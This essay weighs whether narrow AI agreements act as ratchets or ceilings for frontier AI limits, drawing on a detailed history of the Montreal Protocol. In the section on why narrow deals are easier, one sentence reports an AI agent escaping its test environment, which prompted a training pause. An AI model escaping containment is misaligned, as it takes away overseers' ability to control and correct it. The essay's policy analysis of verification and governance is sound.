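# Whether narrow AI agreements lead to broader limits or block them

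## What would it mean for a narrow AI agreement to become a ratchet or a ceiling?

A narrow agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) restricts one use, input or hazard and leaves general development free. A frontier limit is a general restriction on how capable the most advanced AI systems may become, or on how much computing power developers may use to train them. Rival governments have begun to reach narrow agreements, but no two states have yet accepted a frontier limit. People who think a frontier limit is necessary have to judge whether narrow agreements bring it closer or give everyone a reason to stop short of it.

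Narrow agreements usually concern human control over military force. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to an interview with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement covers how armed forces use AI but does not limit what either country can build. In the same interview Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead over China, and earlier that week the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips.

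Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Developers train these systems by having computers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well on its data. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. One way to limit frontier AI is to cap training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a trillion trillion operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times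 the proposed maximum, and newer models have long since exceeded that amount.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that states would ideally approve a dangerous system only after seeing a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. The field does not yet understand safety well enough to write such a rule, so a compute threshold serves as a proxy. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a softer threshold, above which development may continue under rigorous oversight and audits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the heads of OpenAI, called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.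 Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

The narrow deal is easier mainly because the parties give up little that they want. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own (though even here they have made no formal commitments). Bessent said that the understanding with China had "nothing to do with competition", whereas a frontier limit would directly affect competition. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped its test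 environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. States that agreed to a frontier limit would also have to accept such a disadvantage, and trust a rival to do the same.

Checking compliance is the other difficulty. The plan by Scher and colleagues requires inspectors to find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. The plan also restricts some research. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist.

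### Scope, depth and membership

An agreement can grow in scope (what it covers), depth (how much it requires) or membership (who is in it). Some of this growth does not bring it close to a limit on frontier AI.

Suppose three nuclear-armed states sign a treaty that forbids any AI system to order a nuclear launch, and each sends the others a yearly letter confirming that it complies. Over the next decade, forty states without nuclear weapons join. Membership has grown from three to forty-three, but no launch procedure has changed. Now suppose instead that the original three admit no one, but replace the letters with inspections and require two officers to confirm every launch order. The treaty is then deeper, with the same scope and members. If they instead keep the letters and extend the ban to conventional missiles and cyberattacks on power grids, the treaty is wider in scope but no deeper.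 Diplomats could truthfully announce progress in all three cases, but a company in a member state could still train a model of any size.

Real treaties are lopsided in the same way. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its subject is very broad, but Villalobos and Maas (2024) found in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that the convention makes exceptions for private actors, national security, national defence and work done before a system's release, and that its obligations mostly repeat existing international rules. States from outside the group can join only if all the parties consent.

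For a narrow agreement to grow into a limit on frontier AI development, it has to meet three conditions that a count of signatures doesn't measure. Its scope has to expand from particular uses of AI to development itself. Its requirements have to go deep enough for each side to believe the other is complying. And its members have to include the United States and China, where companies do most frontier development.

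### Two claims about probability

A ratchet is a process in which one agreement makes a stronger or wider one more likely, and the parties rarely reverse the steps they have taken. A ceiling is an agreement that makes stronger or wider ones less likely. Under the ratchet hypothesis, a frontier limit is more likely to come into force by a given date in a world with the narrow deal than in the same world without it, and under the ceiling hypothesis it is less likely.

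The two numbers may also be equal, which would mean that the narrow deal changes nothing. That is perhaps the natural starting guess for a brief understanding between two presidents.

Whether a narrow agreement is a ratchet or a ceiling depends on what the diplomats would have done without it. They might have gone home, or they might have spent the same two years trying to agree on a compute cap. Suppose the chance of a frontier limit is 5% if talks lapse, 8% after a narrow deal, and 12% if negotiators pursue the cap directly. Someone who expected the talks to lapse would then see the narrow deal as a ratchet, while someone who expected negotiators to pursue the cap would see it as a ceiling. Much of the disagreement about small steps may come from people assuming different alternatives. Timing also matters, because a limit reached in forty years won't help if the dangerous systems arrive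 in three.

We can't observe what would have happened without a narrow agreement, so people tend to judge its effect by what came next, which can mislead badly. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, grew from covering eight chemicals to about a hundred, but the same pressure may have produced both the early and the later controls. Suppose there are 200 worlds in which signing a narrow AI deal has no effect on whether a frontier limit follows. In 100 of them the public is alarmed about AI, governments sign a deal in 80, and the chance of a limit is 40% with or without a deal. In the other 100 the public is calm, governments sign in only 20, and the chance of a limit is 5% either way. Limits would then follow in about 33% of the worlds with a deal and 12% of those without one, even though the deal made no difference.

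| | Worlds | Limits in alarmed worlds | Limits in calm worlds | Total limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow deal signed | 100 | 32 | 1 | 33 |
| No narrow deal | 100 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The deals in this example had no effect, but a historian comparing the rows would find frontier limits nearly three times as common after a narrow deal.

A long stall is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the chance of a frontier limit within ten years is 2% without a narrow deal. If the deal is a ratchet that doubles that chance, ten years will still pass without a limit 96% of the time, compared with 99% if it is a ceiling that halves the chance. A decade without a limit is therefore almost no evidence of which it was. A stall is evidence against a narrow deal only if a stronger agreement was achievable, so the argument over CORSIA, the international scheme for offsetting part of aviation's emissions, depends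 heavily on what else governments would have done.

Whether anything stronger is achievable for AI became a more active question at the end of 2026. On the day Altman and Brockman published their proposal, Dario Amodei, head of the rival laboratory Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. He also announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Company heads can offer to bind themselves but cannot offer a treaty, and a proposal with no number in it is not yet specific enough for a narrow deal to displace.

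Better evidence comes from the negotiations themselves, such as the staff of a small treaty drafting the larger one, or a delegation refusing a stronger rule by arguing that a weaker one already exists. Experiments can also help, if researchers tell a randomly chosen group about the small step and then compare support for the large one between those who were told and those who weren't.

### The routes from one deal to the next

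A narrow deal could raise the odds of broader limits in some ways and lower them in others at the same time.

Institutions are the most tangible route to a ratchet. A treaty may create regular meetings, a secretariat, technical panels and a procedure for adding rules, and the next agreement can build on these. Villalobos and Maas contrast piecemeal treaties, which regulate a single issue and contain no mechanism for later agreements, with framework conventions, which set general aims and leave the detail to later treaties called protocols. For AI, they favour a hybrid with a wide scope from the outset and specific obligations wherever states already agree. On this view, whether a narrow deal leads to broader limits depends largely on whether it creates such institutions. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the two countries agreed in September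 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which at least gives officials on each side a contact on the other.

A second possibility is that a narrow agreement builds trust, because each side sees the other keep a minor promise and becomes readier to rely on a more demanding one. Scher and colleagues sketch such a path, which they call hypothetical. It begins with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, building on a 2024 understanding between the United States and China about AI and nuclear weapons. Confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs come next, followed by the ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. However, a foreign government cannot easily see whether a human really makes the decisions in another country's command system, and a promise cannot build trust if the other side cannot tell whether it is being kept.

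A narrow agreement sets a precedent, because once two powers have accepted that some AI activity is a proper subject for agreement, neither can easily argue that none is. Some campaigners against autonomous weapons go further and value a ban partly as practice for later agreements. Civilian bodies that deal with AI often leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so they get no practice in bargaining over the interests that a frontier limit would affect.

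A deal can also create new supporters: inspectors, officials whose careers depend on it, and firms that already comply and want their competitors to have to comply too. OpenAI makes a similar argument, that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind.

A narrow agreement would become a ceiling mostly through crowding out, in which a small measure reduces the support, attention or legal room for a larger one. Leaders can hold only so many summits and legislators will take on only so many ratification fights, so a narrow deal may use up the political will that a broader one needs. It also lets politicians claim to have acted. Bessent counted the understanding on military AI among the major achievements of Trump's trip, and a government under pressure to do more about AI can now point to it.

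Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever raised a related worry in 2023. They warned that holding much weaker technology to similar standards would "water down the focus" on the systems that concerned them, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. The warning has some merit, though their company was selling the weaker technology and stood to gain from lighter rules on it.

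Some agreements legally block later ones. An exclusivity clause makes one scheme the only permitted or recognised measure in its field, so a state that wants to go further has to break or renegotiate the agreement. The clause has this effect even if it changes nobody's opinion, and readers can find it in the text from the day of signing.

Activity may also shift to whatever the agreement doesn't cover. Armed forces that may not let AI order a launch can still use it to interpret radar warnings and recommend a response. By the time governments try to limit those uses, the systems may already be in service and have people defending them. Limits on frontier AI can be weakened in the same way. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that compute, data and algorithms all drive AI progress, so a control on compute alone lets progress continue through the other two. Scher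 and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 10²³ in two years. In a little over four years, it would take less than 10²² FLOP, the level below which their own draft requires no approval. This is why they would restrict research as well as chips.

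## How did the Montreal Protocol grow from eight chemicals to about a hundred?

People who argue that small agreements grow usually cite the Montreal Protocol. The treaty protects the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere where ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams, were destroying this layer. On 22 March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that committed them to research and, in general terms, to protecting the ozone layer, but set no limit on any chemical.

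The Protocol followed on 16 September 1987 and covered five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds that firefighters use to put out flames. The original control rules, in *Article 2* from the Ozone Secretariat (the UN office that serves the treaty), required developed countries to freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. The rules required only a freeze for halons, and the 1987 text did not require any country to stop using any of the eight chemicals.

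The table lists what the parties added afterwards. The dates are for developed countries unless it says otherwise, and "zero" allows for small exemptions.

| Step | What the parties agreed | What grew |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | Research, monitoring and general duties; no limits | A broad subject, with no depth |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Five CFCs: freeze from 1989, then cuts of 20% (1993) and 50% (1998). Three halons: freeze from 1992 | Depth, on eight chemicals |
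| London, 1990 | Original CFCs and halons: zero by 2000. New: ten more CFCs and carbon tetrachloride (zero by 2000), methyl chloroform (zero by 2005). HCFCs: reporting only. A fund for developing countries | Scope and depth, with a reason for poorer countries to join |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Halons: zero by 1994. Original CFCs: zero by 1996. New: HBFCs (zero by 1996), HCFCs (zero by 2030), methyl bromide (freeze from 1995) | Scope and depth |
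| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide: 25% cut from 1999, zero by 2005. Licences for imports and exports | Depth |
| Beijing, 1999 | New: bromochloromethane (zero by 2002). Limits on producing HCFCs as well as consuming them | Depth, and scope by one chemical |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs: zero by 2020, and by 2030 in developing countries | Depth |
| Kigali, 2016 | New: 18 HFCs, with an 85% cut by 2036 and cuts of 80–85% by 2045–2047 in developing countries | Scope, which now extended to climate |

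Membership grew separately from the list of chemicals. Countries joined one at a time through the 1990s and 2000s, and by the end of 2009 every UN member state belonged to the Protocol.

The early steps were too weak to solve the problem. NOAA, the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, has projected the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the upper atmosphere under each version of the treaty. Under the 1987 rules, even with the changes agreed in London, the amount would have kept rising, though more slowly. The Copenhagen decisions of 1992 were the first under which the projected amount fell.

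Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), for example, entered the treaty in stages. Manufacturers adopted them as substitutes for CFCs because they do much less damage to the ozone layer. The treaty measures this damage by ozone-depleting potential, the harm per kilogram compared with a reference gas called CFC-11. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, scores 1.0 and HCFC-22 scores 0.055. In 1990 the parties called HCFCs "transitional substances" and asked governments only to report how much they made and traded. Two years later they set a cap and a phase-out date, according to the Ozone Secretariat's text of *The Copenhagen Amendment (1992)*.

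The HCFC cap was generous at first. Each country could consume as much HCFC as it had in 1989, plus 3.1% of its 1989 CFC consumption, both weighted by ozone damage. A country that had consumed 10,000 tonnes of CFC-12 therefore gained 310 weighted tonnes, or about 5,600 actual tonnes of HCFC-22. In 1995, the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* cut the 3.1% to 2.8% and gave developing countries until 2040 to stop consuming HCFCs. In 2007, governments moved the end dates for developed and developing countries forward by ten years, though some equipment already in service could still receive small amounts.

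### How many chemicals does the treaty now cover?

The usual figure of about a hundred counts only ozone-depleting substances. *Montreal Protocol's Kigali Amendment 10th Anniversary* (2026), from IGSD, an environmental policy institute in Washington, puts the number at 100. The treaty's annexes have 96 entries for these substances, and the 18 hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that the parties added in 2016 bring the total to 114. Six of those entries are particular forms of a hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) that the annex already lists, so 108 is arguably the better count.

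Both numbers overstate the growth in one respect, because 34 of the ozone-depleting entries are hydrobromofluorocarbons (HBFCs), which had very little commercial use. The Copenhagen text marks the substances its drafters thought most commercially viable, and these include eight HCFC entries but no HBFCs. Listing the HBFCs cost industry little, but it stopped companies from switching to them once halons were phased out.

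### How do the parties change the rules?

The parties have met every year since 1989, and they can strengthen the treaty by adjustment or by amendment. An adjustment changes the schedule for a chemical already on the list. An amendment can add new chemicals or change the treaty's other provisions.

An adjustment starts with a written proposal, which the Secretariat must circulate at least six months before the meeting. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds majority of those voting. The 1987 rules also required that this majority account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest users great power to block proposals. The London Amendment replaced that test. Under the current text, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the two-thirds must include a majority of the developing countries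 voting and a majority of the other countries voting, so neither group can impose a schedule on the other.

Once the parties adopt an adjustment, it binds all of them, including any that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the UN sends formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. A government that cannot accept the new schedule can leave the treaty by giving a year's notice, but only after being bound by it for four years.

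Amendments are slower. Two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt one if consensus fails, but an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The London, Copenhagen and Kigali amendments each needed 20 ratifications to enter into force. The Copenhagen text also barred states from ratifying it unless they had ratified London, so governments could not accept controls on the later chemicals without accepting those on the earlier ones.

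The London meeting used both procedures on 29 June 1990. The adjustments, which set the new end dates for the original eight chemicals, took effect for all parties on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's copy of the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added twelve chemicals and the fund, took effect in 1992 for the states that had ratified it by then. The last party finished ratifying all four of the 1990s amendments in 2014, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline*.

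Since 1987, Article 2 has also let any party adopt stricter measures than the treaty requires, which is the opposite of an exclusivity clause. A country that wanted to move faster never had to wait for the others.

### Scientific and technical assessments

Article 2 requires the parties to base schedule adjustments and new listings on assessments, which they must carry out under Article 6 at least every four years. Three standing panels prepare these assessments. One covers the science of the ozone layer, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the third the technology and its costs. The panels published their first reports in 1989, in time for the London meeting.

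The technology panel tells governments which uses of a chemical already have a workable substitute, and estimates how much money developing countries will need. According to NOAA, each phase-out schedule depends on factors including the availability of substitutes and how much damage the chemical does. This is why halons, CFCs and methyl bromide have different end dates.

The parties also wrote future reviews into their decisions. In London they agreed to review the CFC schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) records. In 1987 they had also made the deeper cut the default, so the step down to 50% would happen unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

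Because the chemicals end up in the air, scientists can check governments' figures against measurements, but discrepancies can't always be settled quickly. At the parties' meeting in November 2026, the scientific and technology panels presented a gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas. The parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They could not agree on a plan for new monitoring stations.

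### Trade bans, extra time and money

From the start, the Protocol restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, which could otherwise, in principle, have sold cheap CFCs to everyone else. Under the Ozone Secretariat's text of *The London Amendment (1990)*, parties had to ban imports of the original chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. They also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those products from non-parties. A non-party could be exempted from the bans if it showed, with data, that it was complying anyway.

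The London Amendment extended this pressure to chemicals added later. It defined a "State not party" separately for each chemical, to include any member of the Protocol that had not accepted the controls on it. Parties would therefore treat a government that ratified the 1987 treaty but refused the London Amendment as a non-party when trading carbon tetrachloride. But the trade bans did not automatically cover every new substance. The Copenhagen Amendment applied them to HBFCs at once, while the parties added methyl bromide in 1997 and HCFCs in 1999.

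A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person each year could delay its obligations by ten years. It could also measure its cuts against its consumption in 1995–1997 rather than in 1986, when many poorer countries had used very little.

Developing countries also received money from the Multilateral Fund, which the London Amendment created. Developed countries contribute to it according to the scale that sets their UN dues. The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying. For instance, if a refrigerator factory has to replace its equipment to use a different gas, the fund can pay for the conversion but not for the factory itself. An executive committee with balanced membership from developed and developing countries decides how to spend the money.

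The amendment stated that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. If a country could not meet its targets because it had not received them, it could notify the Secretariat. The parties would then have to consider the case before starting any non-compliance procedure against that country.

The fund has operated since 1991. In November 2026 the parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new money and the rest is carried over. The fund now also pays for cuts in HFCs, so the 2016 amendment could rely on a fund that governments had set up about 25 years earlier for other chemicals.

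### CFC-12 from a partial cut to zero

Suppose a developed country consumed 10,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1986 and none of the other four original CFCs. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. The treaty caps the five CFCs as a group, weighted by ozone damage, so a real country could use more of one if it used less of another. The table shows how much the country in this example could consume each year under the three successive schedules.

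| Year | 1987 schedule (tonnes) | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 1995 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 1996 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 1997 | 8,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 1998 | 6,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 1999 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 2000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 48,500 | 24,500 | 5,000 |

The original schedule ran from July to June, so the 1998 figure assumes the country spread its use evenly through the year. London roughly halved the total permitted over the seven years, and Copenhagen cut it to about a tenth of the 1987 figure.

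The controls did not tighten steadily. The London adjustments replaced the 20% cut due in July 1993 with a much larger one in 1995, so for eighteen months the new schedule was looser than the old one. The Copenhagen adjustments eliminated most of this gap before it began by requiring a deep cut in 1994. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992) also allowed consumption to continue after 1996 for uses the parties agreed were essential.

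Developing countries had to freeze their CFC consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and reach zero in 2010. Each of the last three steps came exactly ten years after the same step in the London schedule for developed countries. Copenhagen had brought the developed countries' end date forward to 1996, but the parties did not change the date for developing countries, so the gap between the two end dates was fourteen years. Factories in developed countries could keep making some CFCs for developing ones, but the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2A* shows that this allowance shrank in steps from 2003 and ended in 2010.

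Both of the decisions that took CFC-12 from a 50% cut to zero were adjustments. No government had to ratify anything new.

### HFCs needed an amendment

HFC-134a was one of the main replacements for CFC-12, especially in car air conditioners. HFCs do not deplete ozone, so the treaty did not cover them, but some warm the climate thousands of times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year, largely because companies were using HFCs to replace the CFCs and HCFCs that the Protocol was phasing out.

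The Protocol had no schedule for HFCs that the parties could adjust. They first had to settle whether an ozone treaty could regulate gases that do not deplete ozone. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) explains that the legal justification came from the Vienna Convention, whose general duties cover changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. The Convention's broad wording, which required almost nothing when it was adopted in 1985, allowed the parties to extend the Protocol in 2016.

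The negotiations took seven years and ended in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. The amendment entered into force at the start of 2019. It sorts countries into four groups with different baselines or timetables. Developed countries started cutting in 2019, most developing countries had to freeze their use from 2024, and a smaller group, mostly hot or oil-producing countries, must do so from 2028. All of them can keep using 15–20% of their baseline, whereas CFC-12 had to be phased out completely.

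Ratification is still incomplete. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) recorded 169 ratifications in November 2025, and allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported 176 a year later, out of the Protocol's 198 parties. The 22 that have not ratified include Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine. Iraq, for example, must keep its consumption of CFC-12 at zero, but the treaty sets no limit on how much HFC-134a it may use. For the countries that have ratified, the treaty now controls HFCs, and the parties can tighten the HFC schedules by adjustment.

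## Why did the Montreal Protocol keep growing, and where did it stop?

The Protocol's procedures made it easy to tighten, but they do not explain why governments kept tightening it. If other causes drove the growth, the 1987 treaty may deserve less credit than it usually gets. The order of events helps separate the possible causes.

### Companies with substitutes to sell

The American company DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs and spent about a decade resisting limits on them. By the mid-1980s, CFCs had become a poor business. The United States had banned most CFCs in aerosol cans in the 1970s, which left American factories with spare capacity, and prices had not risen in real terms for more than ten years. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont came to see regulation as a way out of this poor business. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five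 to ten times the price of CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them. But customers would not pay that much while cheap CFCs were still legal.

The timing only partly supports this explanation, because having a substitute was not enough to change DuPont's position without the threat of regulation. The company's chemists had identified possible replacements by the late 1970s, but it stopped funding the research when that threat faded. DuPont backed international limits in September 1986, after the discovery of the ozone hole, when its managers expected strict American rules.

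Even then DuPont, the largest producer, wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted ten. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont preferred the compromise reached in Montreal to a faster phase-out under American law, and it also wanted assurance that European producers would gain no advantage. So DuPont backed a modest treaty partly to avoid stricter rules, but within three years the parties had agreed on a complete phase-out.

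Some of the later controls went against DuPont's plans. The company had hoped to meet as much as 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs, and warned Congress that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in substitutes. Congress still restricted HCFCs in 1990, and the parties to the Protocol capped them two years later. Producers' interests are therefore a better explanation for why opposition to the first treaty collapsed than for why the list of controlled chemicals kept growing.

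### New evidence of ozone loss

Scientific estimates moved policy in both directions. In 1982 and 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss from earlier estimates of 10–15% to 2–4%, and pressure for new rules eased. In the spring of 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. Governments signed the Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about whether industrial chemicals had caused the hole.

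Much firmer evidence arrived almost immediately. Research aircraft found chlorine monoxide in the ozone hole, which tied the damage to CFCs. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The new findings help explain why governments moved so quickly from a 50% cut to a full phase-out. They cannot explain American ratification, because the US Senate unanimously approved the treaty on 14 March, the day before the date on the panel's report.

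Ozone loss over populated countries would have increased the pressure for a ban even without the 1987 agreement. A common cause like this makes it hard to tell whether a narrow agreement led to the broader limits that followed.

### What the technical committees learned

In *Fixing the Climate*, the legal scholar Charles Sabel and the political scientist David Victor treat the Protocol as a success of "experimentalist" governance, in which people close to a problem try out solutions, compare results and spread what works. Their explanation gives the treaty a larger part in its own growth, because its committees did much of the learning.

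Before the treaty, regulators had little idea how far companies could cut their use of CFCs. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes two American studies from 1979 that put the largest achievable cut in US use, at any price, at 25% and 50%. Regulators lacked the technical knowledge to challenge such figures. The Protocol's technology panel, organised in late 1988, recruited engineers mainly from companies that used the chemicals and at first excluded CFC manufacturers. It divided the engineers into groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and other uses.

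Those companies had a strong reason to send good people. The 1987 treaty required a 50% cut, and American firms had already given up CFCs in aerosols, the one large use that was easy to replace, so they needed help with the rest. The groups gave them protection from antitrust law and access to more expertise than even the largest company had. Members came from firms with competing interests, so they had reason to challenge one another's claims. The panel often found that companies could cut further and faster than anyone had thought, and its estimates usually proved right or slightly cautious. Governments could then tighten the schedules with less fear of the cost.

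This is the best evidence that the first agreement helped cause later ones. A binding cut brought in the engineers, and their findings made the next cut easier to accept. A promise to study the problem would probably not have had this effect, since the 1979 studies also involved industry and mostly reinforced its objections. The panel did not influence the 1987 treaty or DuPont's decision in March 1988, because it did not exist yet.

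The process also depended on companies expecting tighter rules. When they thought they could block new controls, they seldom took part seriously and the reports were weak. Methyl bromide, a poisonous gas that farmers used to sterilise soil, shows how an industry could slow the treaty down. Citing research into the delay, Jehn writes that American farm lobbyists won exemptions wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption". Growers later replaced the gas without much disruption.

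### Payments, and the claim that the problem was easy

Payments to developing countries better explain which countries joined than why rich countries tightened their own limits. Industrialised countries accounted for more than 80% of CFC consumption, so they could make most of the early cuts themselves. But consumption elsewhere was growing fast, and if large developing countries had refused to join, they could eventually have undone those cuts. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to create a fund for the payments, which removed one of the main obstacles to a worldwide phase-out.

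Governments still disagree about how much money the fund needs. In May 2026 the technology panel estimated that it would need $1.28–1.76 billion for 2027–2029, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Australia and the United States objected that the previous budget had far exceeded what countries needed. The budget governments agreed in November was little more than half the panel's low estimate.

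A more sceptical view is that the problem was easy and the controls would have grown anyway. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the chemicals were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. In *We need political not technological innovation*, a reply to Sabel and Victor, the political theorist Alyssa Battistoni compares the $2.2 billion annual value of CFC production in 1987 with oil and gas revenue of about $2.5 trillion in 2019. Some tightening didn't depend on the treaty. Early in 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would stop producing CFCs by the end of 1995, and the parties adopted essentially the same deadline in Copenhagen that November.

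However, the problem did not look easy beforehand. Governments had been deadlocked for ten years, and experts in 1979 thought that a cut of more than half was out of reach. The United States could close its own factories without a treaty, but not those in Europe, the Soviet Union or China. On balance, the small size of the industry made a phase-out affordable, and the ozone hole made it urgent. The treaty itself sped up the search for substitutes and extended the cuts to countries that would probably have moved more slowly. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that politics, science and economic incentives were all necessary, which is plausible, though a single case can't prove it.

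### HFCs and the seven years before Kigali

The phase-out of CFCs and HCFCs created the market for HFCs, so a treaty aimed at one harm contributed to another. In 1997, 19 years before the parties agreed to limit HFC-134a, Maxwell and Briscoe reported that some car industry executives were already worried about its environmental future.

The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) projects that, without the amendment, HFC emissions would have risen from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. The 2050 figure is almost 8% of the world's emissions in 2025. HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Despite the growth in HFCs, the Protocol has reduced warming overall, because the CFCs it phased out are also powerful greenhouse gases.

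Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the treaty in 2009. India, China and other developing countries objected that the gases belonged under the climate treaties, which set no binding limits for them at the time. Many were also phasing out HCFCs under the schedule agreed in 2007, often by switching to HFCs. The proposal would have required factories to abandon a gas they were only just adopting, and substitutes did not exist for every use. Countries with very hot climates doubted that the alternatives would work well in their air conditioners.

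The Chinese and American presidents agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs, which weakened the opposition. The remaining countries accepted limits in return for later deadlines and money from the fund. Even with an established treaty, 15 years passed between the first proposal and the first limit on most developing countries.

### Chemicals and uses outside the controls

Factories may still make unlimited amounts of CFCs and other controlled chemicals as feedstock, meaning ingredients used up in making something else. Governments exempted feedstock because they assumed that well-run plants leaked about 0.5% of what they produced and that production would decline. Instead, feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical leak at 3.6% of production,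 counting losses in production, transport and use.

At these rates, ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine above the middle latitudes would return to their 1980 level in 2073, seven years later than if plants leaked only 0.5%. Weighted by ozone damage, emissions of the chemicals studied were equivalent to about 90,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2024. Reimann and colleagues project that they will fall to 63,000 tonnes in 2050 on the present course, or to 30,000 with the lower leak rate.

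Part of the increase comes from another round of substitution, as companies replace HFCs with hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which break down quickly in the air and which the treaty does not control. The feedstock for some HFOs is carbon tetrachloride, an ozone-depleting chemical, an estimated 4.3% of which leaks. Luke Western, one of the researchers, called this "quite ironic" in Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected*. In November 2025 the parties postponed a decision on feedstocks.

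The treaty also exempts methyl bromide that exporters use to kill pests in goods before shipment or under quarantine rules. NOAA estimates that ending these emissions would bring the return to 1980 levels forward by two years. The treaty does not control dichloromethane, a common solvent. Most of this "very short-lived" substance breaks down before it reaches the ozone layer, but its emissions are large and growing. These emissions remove about one Dobson unit of ozone, or roughly a third of 1% of the global average.

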